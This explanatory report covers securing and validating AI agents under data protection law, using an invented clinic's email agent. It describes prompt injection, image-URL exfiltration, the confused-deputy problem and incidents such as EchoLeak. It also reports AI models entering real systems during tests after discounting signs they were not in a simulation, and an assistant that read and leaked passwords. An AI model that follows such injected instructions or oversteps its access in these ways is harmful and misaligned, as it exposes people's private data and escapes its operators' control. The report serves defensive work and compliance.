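# Data protection, privacy compliance and resistance to unauthorised access in AI agents

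## What these agents are and what security validation must show

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools, often with a memory and credentials for other systems. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, a payment or an email. For security purposes, an agent differs from a chatbot in that software executes much of the agent's output, while a person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer.

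Security validation means gathering evidence, before release and after changes, that an agent meets stated security and privacy requirements. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for the compliance of any agent they develop, deploy or build into their systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

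The running example is an invented clinic whose use of an agent goes well beyond that advice. The clinic has 40,000 patients and receives 1,000 emails a day. Its agent reads the emails, queries patient records, changes appointments, issues refunds and replies. The language model runs on an outside company's servers, while the mailbox, the records and the payment system belong to the clinic. Because this work is risky and involves sensitive data, the clinic needs unusually good evidence before it switches the agent on.

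### One email, step by step

Suppose a patient writes that the clinic charged twice for a visit in March, and asks to move Thursday's appointment to the following week.

1. The email arrives, and the agent's software pastes it into a prompt, the text from which the model works, beside the clinic's standing instructions and a list of tools. Personal data enter here: a name, an address, perhaps a symptom. So does untrusted content, meaning anything an outsider could have written or altered, because anybody can write to the clinic.
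2. The model breaks the task into steps: find the patient, check the March payments, look for free slots.
3. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a function and its parameters. Ordinary software around the model picks up the call, attaches the clinic's credential and sends the query to the database.
4. The result comes back as more text in the prompt. It includes health data, and it may include further untrusted content, such as a letter that the patient uploaded last year.
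5. The software stores what later steps or later conversations may need, for instance that this patient prefers mornings. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection authority, points out that language models have no memory of their own, so developers must add one. Activity logs form a further store, and they fill up with personal data too.
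6. The agent moves the appointment, refunds the duplicate payment and sends a reply. Each of these actions is another tool call, and the loop runs again until the task is complete or the software reaches a limit.

Data leave the clinic well before the agent sends its reply. AEPD treats calls to internet services as partial outputs, which may carry personal data without the user or the organisation noticing. Every prompt, including the patient's record, goes to the model company. By the last step, one program combines a stranger's text, a patient's health data and the ability to move money. A design rule called the Rule of Two forbids this combination unless a human supervises.

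### Terms from data protection and from security

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An email address counts, and so does an appointment time that staff can link to a patient. Health data are a special category with extra protection. The EU is debating changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed in October 2026 to negotiate for keeping the existing definition of personal data.

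A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor processes the data on the controller's behalf. The clinic is a controller, and the model company is a processor so long as it only serves the clinic's purposes. AEPD classes the agent as a means of processing, so it is neither a controller nor a processor. AEPD suggests starting the analysis by imagining people in the agent's place. If an office assistant books an employee's business trip, no new party handles the data, but if the employer hires a travel agency, the agency is a processor. The same is true when software makes the booking.

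Security engineers classify harm to data as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when one patient's results reach another patient, integrity when someone or something wrongly alters a record, and availability when staff cannot open the appointment book. An agent that can both read and write data puts all three at risk.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker enters the text as a request to the agent, and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads. AEPD gives the example of an email containing a command in white text on a white background. The recipient can't see the command, but it takes effect when the agent summarises the message. A malicious email to the clinic is indirect injection because the sender can reach the agent only through the mailbox. If a receptionist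 types a request telling the agent to ignore the clinic's rules, that is direct injection.

Exfiltration means moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it, and it can happen without the agent appearing to send anything. In one technique AEPD describes, an attacker uses text to instruct the agent to load an image from the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the image's web address. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log.

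### Why ordinary software testing falls short

When an agent gives the right output for a known test input, developers cannot safely assume that it will give the same answer tomorrow or that it will never execute a customer's text as a command. They usually make both assumptions about other programs that pass such a test.

AI agents lack a protection that websites have against SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written site runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database engine never interprets the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompts have no equivalent. A language model predicts the next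 token, a word or part of one, from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from the text it is meant to process. An applicant can therefore hide a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and counts it among six architectural weaknesses that explain why the same threats recur across different agents.

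Developers can train a model to favour genuine instructions, or mark outside text as data, and David C accepts that marking makes attacks harder. Filtering for known attack phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. A test built from known phrases has the same weakness, because a pass shows only that the agent resisted those phrases. David C also thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix. This is an unproven judgement about how current models work, but a clinic that relies on it being wrong puts its patients' records at risk.

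The same email can also lead to different actions on different days. AEPD explains that a single changed token or a delayed response from one service can change an agent's whole plan, as can changes in its memory or the connected services. It does not regard this variability as inherent to agents. A team can regain much of the repeatability by controlling versions, sources and settings, though this takes more effort than with conventional software. Errors also compound. If a badly formed query returns only some of a patient's payments and the model treats the list as complete, the agent will tell the patient that there was no double charge.

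At the clinic's volume, a fault that affects one email in a thousand would occur about once a day, yet a test of 100 emails would miss it about nine times in ten. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, in which case even a large test could overstate how safe the agent is.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also do harm with access it legitimately holds, so access controls are not enough. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this problem, which predates language models, through a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write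 to files in that directory, which also held the billing file. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data because the compiler had permission to write there.

Nobody had broken in, and the code that wrote the output was correct when written. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer's permissions and its own licence, with no way to specify which applied to which file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The customer would have to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

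The clinic's agent is in the compiler's position. It has access to 40,000 records, while the typical sender is entitled to one. Suppose a man writes to ask when his former wife has her next appointment, and the agent looks it up and tells him. The query uses a valid credential and passes every access check, and the log shows nothing unusual. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same pattern in a procurement agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool uses the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions ran under a trusted identity.

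David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Tymshare's programmers could change what the compiler did with each authority, but a model's tool calls depend on all the text in its prompt, including any that an attacker wrote, so no instruction in the prompt can reliably keep two authorities apart. Hardy's idea still works in the software that executes the calls, if that software limits each query to the record of the patient who sent the message. A tester who reads only the agent's replies cannot tell whether the clinic has built in that limit.

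### Overreach, manipulation and break-in

A patient's record in the wrong inbox can have quite different causes, and the cause determines which test would have caught it.

The agent may overreach with no attacker involved. For example, if a patient asks for an earlier slot, the agent might cancel somebody else's appointment to create one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a similar incident in Australia in August 2026, in which an assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list. Patients will not notice some overreach, such as an agent opening a full medical history to answer a question about parking. The ICO lists processing beyond what the task requires among the new risks of agents. Testing with ordinary emails will reveal such failures, provided the tester checks what the agent opened as well as what it wrote.

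In a manipulation attack, an adversary uses text to steer the agent without altering its software or stealing its credentials. Routine mail may never reveal this weakness, so testers have to write attacks. Insiders can also manipulate the agent, and AEPD groups their attacks with unauthorised processing on the ground that permission to use an agent does not include permission to attack it.

An outsider can also bypass the model by breaking into the systems around it or stealing the secret key the agent uses to log in. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect poorly. A thief with the clinic's key can query the database without going through the model, so better instructions to the model would make no difference. For these attacks, the clinic needs conventional security testing of its servers, accounts and key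 storage.

A real attack can span these categories, as in the procurement case, which starts with a compromised tool and continues with crafted requests. Xu and colleagues instead sort threats by whether they come from inside the agent, from an external adversary or from the agent's interactions. AEPD separates threats that arise from authorised processing from those that arise from unauthorised processing, and a security team could easily miss the first kind. An agent that keeps every patient's email in memory indefinitely may break data protection law even when it is working as its owner configured it and there is no intruder, so the clinic has to establish more than resistance to attack.

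### From requirement to decision

Validation produces a requirement, a test of it, evidence from the test and a decision that rests on the evidence. The requirement has to be specific enough to fail. "The agent protects patient data" gives a tester nothing to measure, whereas "the agent discloses a patient's data only to that patient" does. For the clinic, one line of work for each kind of failure might look like this:

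| Failure | Requirement | Test | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach | The agent opens only the record of the patient who wrote | Run ordinary emails through the agent many times | Log of every record opened, matched to the sender | Whether the agent may query records without staff approval |
| Manipulation | No email leads the agent to disclose another patient's data | Send emails with hidden instructions, and revise the ones that fail | All tool calls and replies, with the share of attacks that succeeded | Whether the agent may reply unsupervised |
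| Break-in or theft | The agent's key does not open the database from outside the clinic's network | Try a copy of the key from an outside machine | The database's access log | Whether to connect the agent to live records |

Running the agent provides only some of the evidence. AEPD also recommends verification, which means checking the system against its specification through reviews, inspections and code analysis, for instance to confirm that data flows match those the organisation declared. It warns against adding more and more protective measures without analysing whether they work, which it calls "security theatre".

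The clinic should record which versions of the model, instructions and tools produced each test result, and name the person who decides whether to release the agent, release it with limits such as staff approval for every refund, or hold it back. When the model company ships an update, the old results apply to a system the clinic no longer runs, so the clinic has to rerun the affected tests.

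## Mapping what the agent can reach and how it could be misused

A requirement such as "the agent opens only the record of the patient who wrote" depends on knowing which records the agent can open, so the clinic first maps the agent's reach. It lists the parts of the system, diagrams how data move between them, marks where outsiders' text enters and where data can leave, and ranks possible misuses by likelihood and by harm to people.

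### Listing the parts

The list covers data stores, tools, credentials, memories, logs and outside services, and it should describe the system as it actually runs. Design documents may be out of date, since AEPD notes that some agent services are simple enough for end users to connect components themselves. A receptionist may have linked a shared calendar that no document mentions. The clinic's list might begin like this:

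| Item | Personal data | Who can write to it | Where the data can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Names, addresses, symptoms | Anyone with an email address | Prompts, logs |
| Patient records | Health data on 40,000 people | Staff, and patients who upload letters | Prompts, replies |
| Appointment book | Names, times, type of visit | Staff, the agent | Prompts, replies |
| Payment system | Amounts, payers' notes | Payers, staff, the agent | Prompts, the card company |
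| Agent's memory | Preferences, and whatever else the agent saves | The agent, from anything it has read | Later prompts, including other patients' |
| Activity logs | Copies of much of the above | The agent's software | Support staff, an outside logging company |
| Model company | Every prompt | The company | Wherever the contract allows |
| Keys for mail, records and payments | None, but each key opens a system | IT staff | Anyone who copies them |

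Some of these data concern people who never wrote to the clinic, such as a mother whose illness a patient mentions. Attached files may also carry hidden metadata, including authors' names, locations and editing history. The AEPD lists failure to remove this metadata as a separate threat.

The clinic should list everything each tool and credential permits alongside what the task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not determine which actions its holder may take. For instance, the clinic's refund tool may accept any amount, even though the task only requires refunding the amount of the duplicate charge.

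### Drawing the flows and marking the entrances and exits

The next step is to draw a data flow diagram. *An Introduction to LIINE4DU 1.0* (AEPD, 2024), which describes a method for finding privacy threats, also starts with this diagram. Its four elements are external entities (such as patients), processes (such as the agent's software), data stores, and the flows between them.

For the billing email, the arrows follow the message from the mailbox to the reply, and each prompt sent to the model company has its own arrow. The clinic labels every arrow with the data sent, the purpose and the credential used.

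The clinic then marks every flow that carries untrusted content. These flows include the email and its attachments, uploaded letters, and the notes payers type into a bank transfer. The mark has to follow the text through later steps. AEPD describes attacks in which malicious text enters early, passes through several transformations and takes effect only after the agent has lost track of its origin. Other attacks lie dormant until a particular event, such as an export. If the agent saves a summary of an email in March and reads it back in June, the summary is as untrusted as the email, so the clinic marks the memory too.

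An exit is any flow that takes data out of the clinic or lets the agent change something. Replies, refunds and appointment changes are easy to spot. Less obvious exits include calls to the model provider and any image or link that a mail program loads automatically when someone opens a message. A refund may also have a reference line, which can carry text out of the clinic.

Once the marks are in place, the clinic looks for paths that lead from untrusted content, through sensitive data, to an exit. The current design has many such paths, because any email can influence a query and any query result can end up in a reply.

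### Ranking misuse by likelihood and harm

For personal data, AEPD wants threats ranked by harm to the people whose data the organisation holds, whereas security teams often rank them by damage to the organisation. AEPD warns that neutral or even well-meant actions can harm these people. Refund fraud would cost the clinic money but hurt few patients, so it should rank lower under AEPD's approach than in a ranking by financial loss.

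The former husband who asks about an appointment needs no technical skill, so this misuse is likely. It harms one person at a time, but the harm could be severe. Using a hidden instruction to make the agent send out the whole database takes skill and luck, but it could harm 40,000 people at once.

Rough numbers help to compare the two. Suppose the clinic guesses that one impersonator a month would succeed, and that all 40,000 records would leak once in 50 years. Impersonation then exposes 12 people a year, and the large leak exposes an average of 800. Even if the clinic has overestimated the likelihood of the large leak tenfold, the average is still 80. But these averages don't measure severity. A violent man who learns where his former wife will be on Thursday may do more harm than a thief who holds her record among thousands of others. The clinic should keep likelihood, number of people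 and severity in separate columns, and put both cases near the top.

AEPD also warns that an outdated threat model leads to wrong decisions, so the clinic has to revise the map whenever it adds a tool or connects another data store.

### The Rule of Two

The Rule of Two is a quick way to check the finished map. It comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. AEPD dates the original rule to 2021, but Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, records that Chromium added it in 2019.

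Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, code may have no more than two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In a language such as C++, a programming mistake can corrupt memory, and an attacker who sends the right input may be able to take control of the program and gain whatever privileges it has. Chromium's security team generally refuses new code with all three properties. The developer can rewrite it in a memory-safe language, run it in a sandbox with few privileges, or accept input only from a source whose identity the browser can verify cryptographically.

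Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to prompt injection. Within one session, meaning until the agent starts again with an empty prompt, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. The two versions differ somewhat. A browser developer can replace an unsafe language with a safe one, but an agent developer has no safe model to switch to, because every current model can mistake data for instructions. Meta's version in effect treats that weakness as fixed and splits privilege into access and action.

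AEPD adopted the rule as a minimum threshold in its February 2026 guide. The guide's example of a forbidden design is an agent that answers email automatically with unrestricted access to sensitive information, and the clinic's agent is very close to that. AEPD reads "action" broadly, to include changing the agent's long-term memory and copying sensitive information to another store inside the organisation. On that reading, the clinic's agent takes an action when it saves a note that a patient prefers mornings.

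### Three redesigns for the clinic

The clinic's agent has all three properties, so the clinic has to remove or supervise one of them.

It could let the agent keep reading the emails and records but have staff approve each reply, refund and appointment change it drafts. At a minute per email, checking 1,000 emails a day would take nearly 17 hours of staff time, or about two full-time posts. The checking may also become less careful, since people who have approved hundreds of good drafts tend to stop reading them. Meta cites a user blindly confirming a warning as one way a compliant design can still fail. The approval screen should at least show whose record the draft draws on, since a polite and accurate reply may contain the wrong patient's appointment.

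Meta would also accept automatic messages to trusted recipients. The clinic could let the agent reply without approval to the address on the patient's record. This would stop the former husband if he writes from his own account, but not an attacker who is himself a patient, because the clinic has his address on record too. Refunds and appointment changes would still need approval.

Alternatively, the clinic could keep the records and the actions and remove the untrusted content by taking requests through a web form instead of email. The patient logs in, chooses "move an appointment" and picks a free slot, and no free text reaches the agent. This would work better than Meta's suggestion of limiting an email agent to trustworthy senders such as close friends, because a clinic can't vouch for 40,000 patients, and anyone who takes over a patient's mailbox would write from a familiar address.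 The agent must also be unable to open old letters and payers' notes, since outsiders wrote those as well. This design is less flexible. Staff would have to answer everything that does not fit the form, and patients who struggle with websites would get slower service.

The remaining option is to keep the emails and the actions and remove the sensitive data. The agent could explain opening hours, parking and prices, and pass everything else to staff. It could no longer investigate a double charge or change appointments, because the appointment book shows who is seeing which doctor. AEPD's wording is a further difficulty, because in this case it bars access to "sensitive information or personal data", and every patient's email contains personal data, including the sender's address. The clinic could limit the exposure by handling each email in a fresh session with no memory, so that an instruction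 in one message could not reach another patient's data, but a strict reader of AEPD could still object.

Developers can also combine configurations. Meta accepts changing the configuration during a session if this breaks the path from untrusted content to harmful action, such as by switching off communication before the agent opens internal systems. Similarly, Chromium has a sandboxed process read a complicated file and pass on only a simple, fixed message. The clinic could have one session read the email and fill in a short form, and a second act on it. An attacker could still cause a false entry, such as a request to cancel a real appointment, so the second session would have to check every value it receives.

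For the first release, the clinic would do well to send routine appointment changes through the web form and keep staff approval for the rest. If the form handles 600 of the 1,000 daily messages, approving the other 400 takes less than seven hours, which is one person's working day.

### What the rule leaves out

Meta itself does not consider the rule sufficient. The rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection, and it doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in a reply. It also doesn't account for how much data an agent can reach. An agent that can open one record and an agent that can open 40,000 both have property B, although the second could do far more damage.

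AEPD adds that the Rule of Two concerns only cybersecurity. Data protection law also requires the clinic to ask whether the data are complete, up to date and free of bias, whether the agent uses more data than it needs, and whether special limits apply because a decision rests on health data or affects a child. If staff approved every action, the clinic's agent would satisfy the rule even if it used more data than it needed, for example by reading a full medical history to answer a question about parking.

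### Privacy threats and security threats

A list of known threats helps the clinic to find problems that a check of three properties will miss. AEPD recommends its own framework, LIINE4DU, for agents. AEPD derived it from LINDDUN, an established method of privacy threat modelling, and added inaccuracy, exclusion, data breach and deception. The name is an acronym of ten threats:

| Threat | What it involves | An example at the clinic |
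|---|---|---|
| Linking | Joining data to learn more about someone | The agent infers fertility treatment from payments and visit times |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is | A summary without names describes the only patient with a rare disease |
| Inaccuracy | Using wrong, old, incomplete or biased data | The agent writes to an address that the patient left two years ago |
| Non-repudiation | Tying a claim to a person in a way that harms their rights | A log proves that a patient asked about addiction treatment |
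| Exclusion | Failing to serve someone adequately | The agent misreads emails in poor English, and their senders wait longer |
| Detecting | Deducing that data or actions exist | The reply "we cannot discuss her appointment" confirms that she is a patient |
| Data breach | Loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure | A hidden instruction sends records to an outsider |
| Deception | Manipulating someone into a harmful decision | The agent pressures a patient to drop a refund claim |
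| Data disclosure | Collecting, keeping or sharing too much | The model company receives a full history for a parking question |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Leaving people uninformed or unable to intervene | Patients don't know that an agent reads their email |

AEPD treats deception, excessive disclosure, unawareness and most data breaches as direct breaches of the GDPR. If the clinic finds one of these on its map, it has to remove the threat before it processes any data. The other threats may or may not break the law, so the clinic has to judge them case by case. The framework assumes that the clinic has already established that its processing is lawful.

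The main security list comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP (2025) describes its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as a peer-reviewed framework to which more than 100 specialists contributed. As Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarise it, the list covers:

1. Goal hijack, in which hidden instructions redirect the agent.
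2. Misuse of legitimate tools.
3. Abuse of identity and privileges, for instance through leaked credentials.
4. Weaknesses in the supply chain of tools and components.
5. Unexpected execution of code.
6. Poisoning of memory or context.
7. Insecure communication between agents.
8. Failures that cascade through automated systems.
9. Exploitation of people's trust in the agent.
10. Rogue agents, which conceal what they do or act on their own.

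Most of these apply to the clinic. The ninth is a particular danger if staff approve every action, because a confident explanation from the agent can persuade them to approve a harmful one. Communication between agents is relevant only if the clinic splits the agent in two.

The hidden instruction that sends out patient records falls under both lists, but OWASP's is much better for explaining how it happened. LIINE4DU by design leaves out who is behind a threat, so a poisoned memory, a compromised tool and a clerk's mistake may all be recorded as a data breach. However, it also covers harm that occurs without an attack. Nothing in OWASP's ten headings would lead a tester to check whether a refusal reveals that someone is a patient, or whether people who write poor English get worse service. The clinic should apply LIINE4DU to every element of the diagram, and OWASP's list to every tool, credential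 and memory. It should not let the security team choose one list for the whole job, because the team would probably choose OWASP's and miss harms like these.

### Incidents in which an organisation's own agent failed

Recorded incidents are a good test of the map, since each one followed a path that a complete map should contain.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and files to answer questions. An outsider could send an email containing disguised instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee, it could follow the instructions and place confidential data in its answer in a form that made the employee's own software send the data to the attacker without a click. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attacker could reach everything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf. It traces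 the flaw to Copilot mixing outsiders' text with internal documents in one prompt and relying on several filters that each had a gap. The missing safeguards were a firm separation between the two kinds of text, access rules based on where a text came from, and tighter control of outgoing requests.

Copilot could not send emails by itself, but data could still leave when its answer was displayed. A designer could easily have missed this and concluded that Copilot satisfied the Rule of Two, because it had untrusted input and sensitive access but no apparent way to communicate externally. The clinic should therefore test what its staff's software loads when a draft appears on screen, even if the agent has no permission to send anything.

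*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, Microsoft repaired its servers in May 2025, and no one has reported a victim. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite EchoLeak among risks that are "not theoretical". That description is fair for the mechanism, which worked on a commercial product, but EchoLeak is not evidence that anyone stole data.

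*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes Shadowleak, a similar flaw in a ChatGPT research agent with access to a user's Gmail. The data would have left from the service's servers, so the employer's monitoring might have missed it. The clinic should note on its map whose computers each exit runs on, because it cannot monitor an exit at the model company through its own logs.

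*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by TechRadar in November 2026, describes a leak that involved no attacker. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant could not find a configuration file, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords and access tokens for a human resources system. It had read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The missing safeguard was a limit on which secrets the assistant could read. The Rule of Two would not have flagged the problem, because nobody had fed the assistant malicious text. The article is tagged with NordLayer, a security vendor, and one of its products, so the account may come from a company with something to sell. The failure is still plausible, and the clinic can check for it by listing every password on the machine where its agent runs.

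Agents have also reached real systems during tests. In *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, Markovic (2026) writes that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left the test environment open to the internet. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation. It judged that they had discounted evidence that they were not and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The tests lacked a network barrier that someone had checked. The clinic's test copy of the agent must therefore have no working keys to live records and no open route to the internet, even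 if the agent is told it is in a simulation.

In October 2026, CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, issued a warning about similar events from the affected organisations' side. Agents in testing had reached live systems at Indian organisations and opened personal and confidential records. *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms' Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that CERT-In named exposed credentials, public code and overly permissive cloud roles as the causes. None of the organisations had noticed. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) reports that every case came to light only when the model provider disclosed it after an internal review. The organisations therefore needed both narrower cloud roles and a way to detect unauthorised access to their records.

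### Incidents in which attackers used an agent or stole its keys

An AI agent can attack an organisation that runs no agents itself. In September 2026 AEPD announced the first breach reported to it in which the attacker had apparently used an AI agent. *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* describes an agent that scanned files for weaknesses, logged in and then searched the application until it found a flaw. It used that flaw to alter personal data and access invoices.

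The affected organisation supplied this account, and AEPD cautions that it still needs analysis. AEPD also points out that the use of a particular model doesn't mean that anyone compromised the model or its provider. The sequence of events suggests that the login needed better protection and the application needed earlier repair, both of which are conventional security measures. The clinic's patient database would need them even if the clinic had never bought an agent. The incident is not evidence of how often organisations' own agents fail.

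The Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025 followed another path. Drift, an AI chat product for company websites, held access tokens to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores client records. Google's threat intelligence team reported that August that attackers had obtained these tokens, used them to export data from many companies' accounts, and searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. The tokens opened the accounts directly, so the attackers did not need to manipulate the chat agent. Tokens with a narrower scope and an alarm on bulk exports would have limited the loss. On the clinic's map, this path starts at the keys and bypasses the mailbox and the model, so none of the three redesigns would block it.

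### What the cases cannot show about frequency

The AEPD says that one notification does not establish a statistical trend. The other cases don't either, even taken together. Estimating how often agents leak data would require the number of agents in use, the number of tasks they complete and a reliable count of failures. The reports give none of these figures.

The number of failures is uncertain. The Indian organisations would not have known about theirs if the model provider had kept quiet, and other victims may still not know. The same event can also appear in a company's disclosure, a government warning and several news stories, so adding up reports can count it more than once. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI and Anthropic have tens of thousands of possible breaches by agents under review. That number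 would be alarming if most of the breaches were serious, but an investigation may find that many were trivial or not breaches at all.

O'Flaherty also observes that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. This is weaker evidence for controls than it appears, because attacks that controls stop rarely make the news. Measuring how much a control helps would require comparing similar agents with and without it.

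The clinic can still use the published cases to confirm that a path exists and belongs on its map, but it should estimate likelihoods from its own mail. Staff can count how many messages in a month ask about somebody else's appointment. That count gives a better estimate of how likely a request like the former husband's is than any published incident does.

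## Deciding who is legally responsible and what the agent may do with personal data

Once the clinic knows where personal data flow, it has to work out who is legally responsible for each flow and whether the law allows it. In the EU, the main law is the GDPR. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and since February 2026 the two have had different rules on automated decisions.

### Controller or processor

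An agent can't be held legally responsible. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agentic AI, the ICO rejects the idea that agents are legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. It accepts that organisations lose some control as agents become more autonomous, but they still decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to tolerate.

An agent that runs entirely on the clinic's own computers adds no new party. Most agents call outside services, and AEPD classifies each service by the data it receives and the role its owner would have if a person did the same work. Applied to the clinic, with a few services added for illustration, its distinctions give these results:

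| Service the agent calls | What passes | Role of its owner | What the clinic needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public holiday calendar | Dates only | None | Nothing under the GDPR |
| Model company | Every prompt, including health data | Processor | A contract that meets Article 28 |
| Logging company | Copies of prompts and tool calls | Processor | A contract that meets Article 28 |
| Translation service | A patient's email | Processor | A contract that meets Article 28 |
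| Patient's insurer | Treatments and their cost | Separate controller | A legal basis for sending the data |
| Public register of insured people | A patient's insurance status | Separate controller | A legal basis for the lookup |

The calendar's owner has a legal role if it can link the request to a particular user. AEPD treats a service's owner as a processor if the service stores a user's earlier requests to answer later ones, even when the requests contain no personal information.

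The AEPD gives the example of a health facility whose agent automatically sends an insurer the cost of care that a policy covers. The data pass from one controller to another, because the insurer uses them for its own purpose, settling what it owes under the policy. This limits what the facility can do after a mistake. A processor must follow the facility's documented instructions and delete or return the data when the contract ends, but the facility can't impose these duties on the insurer. If the agent attaches a full medical history to a claim for one X-ray, the facility has disclosed too much and has no contractual right to get the history back.

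If the model company keeps the clinic's prompts to train its next model, it has chosen its own purpose for the data, and Article 28 makes it a controller for that use. AEPD names retraining and security as typical extra uses. It accepts that some may be lawful, but expects the clinic to read the terms, establish whether each use is lawful and consider alternatives before connecting the service.

An agent can also create such relationships by itself. Suppose a patient writes in Polish and the agent pastes the email into a free translation website that the clinic has no contract with. The site asks visitors to let it reuse their text, and the agent clicks "accept". AEPD holds that a controller must not let an agent give consent automatically without some control. The clinic can avoid the problem by approving in advance the services the agent may use.

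If the clinic buys the whole agent from a vendor, the vendor is a processor and the company that supplies its model is a sub-processor, so the clinic has to check the entire chain. The ICO lists the division of roles along this chain as one of the new risks of agents. It also expects suppliers to check before a sale that their system suits the customer's task, but the clinic remains responsible for its own choice even if the supplier fails to do this.

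### Whether the agent needs a new legal basis

Article 6 of the GDPR requires all processing of personal data to have one of six legal bases, such as consent, a legal obligation or a contract with the person concerned. A private clinic that moves an appointment or refunds a double charge can usually rely on its contract with the patient. A public clinic would more often rely on its public task.

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) does not regard the use of an agent as a purpose for processing personal data in itself. If a clinic's agent does a receptionist's job with the same data, the clinic can rely on the legal basis it already has, but any processing the agent adds needs its own basis. Security measures around the agent also add processing, and AEPD considers legitimate interests a sufficient basis for it if the measures are necessary and proportionate.

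Long-term memory is harder to justify. AEPD discusses a customer service agent that saves past cases to improve its answers. The controller has to ask whether the agent needs customers' personal data for this, and whether it may use one customer's data each time it deals with another. If the clinic's agent learns from a patient's complaint that the card company sometimes charges twice at midnight, it can store that fact without the patient's name or the date and reason for the visit.

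Purpose limitation also requires the clinic to collect data for specified, explicit purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will define purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. "Assisting patients" would be too broad, since it excludes almost nothing. "Moving, cancelling and confirming appointments at the patient's request" is much better, and a tester can check the agent's log against it.

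Suppose the clinic also wants the agent to read old emails and predict who will miss an appointment. This is a new purpose, and a private clinic would probably rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The test, as AEPD sets it out, requires the clinic to identify the interest clearly, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that patients' interests and rights do not override it. Filling empty slots is a clear interest. But reading the emails is probably unnecessary, because the appointment book already records who missed earlier visits, so the plan fails on necessity, before the clinic has to weigh its interest against the patients' interests and rights.

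A version that uses only the appointment book might pass the second step. The clinic would then have to consider what happens to the patients the system labels unreliable. Some may miss visits because of depression, and offering them worse slots would penalise them for their illness.

### Health data and what the agent infers

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. The clinic therefore needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. Clinics usually rely on the exception for providing health care and managing health services, which applies only if someone with a duty of professional secrecy is responsible for the data. Member states may add conditions for health data, so the clinic should check its national rules on sharing records with contractors before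 it sends any to a model company.

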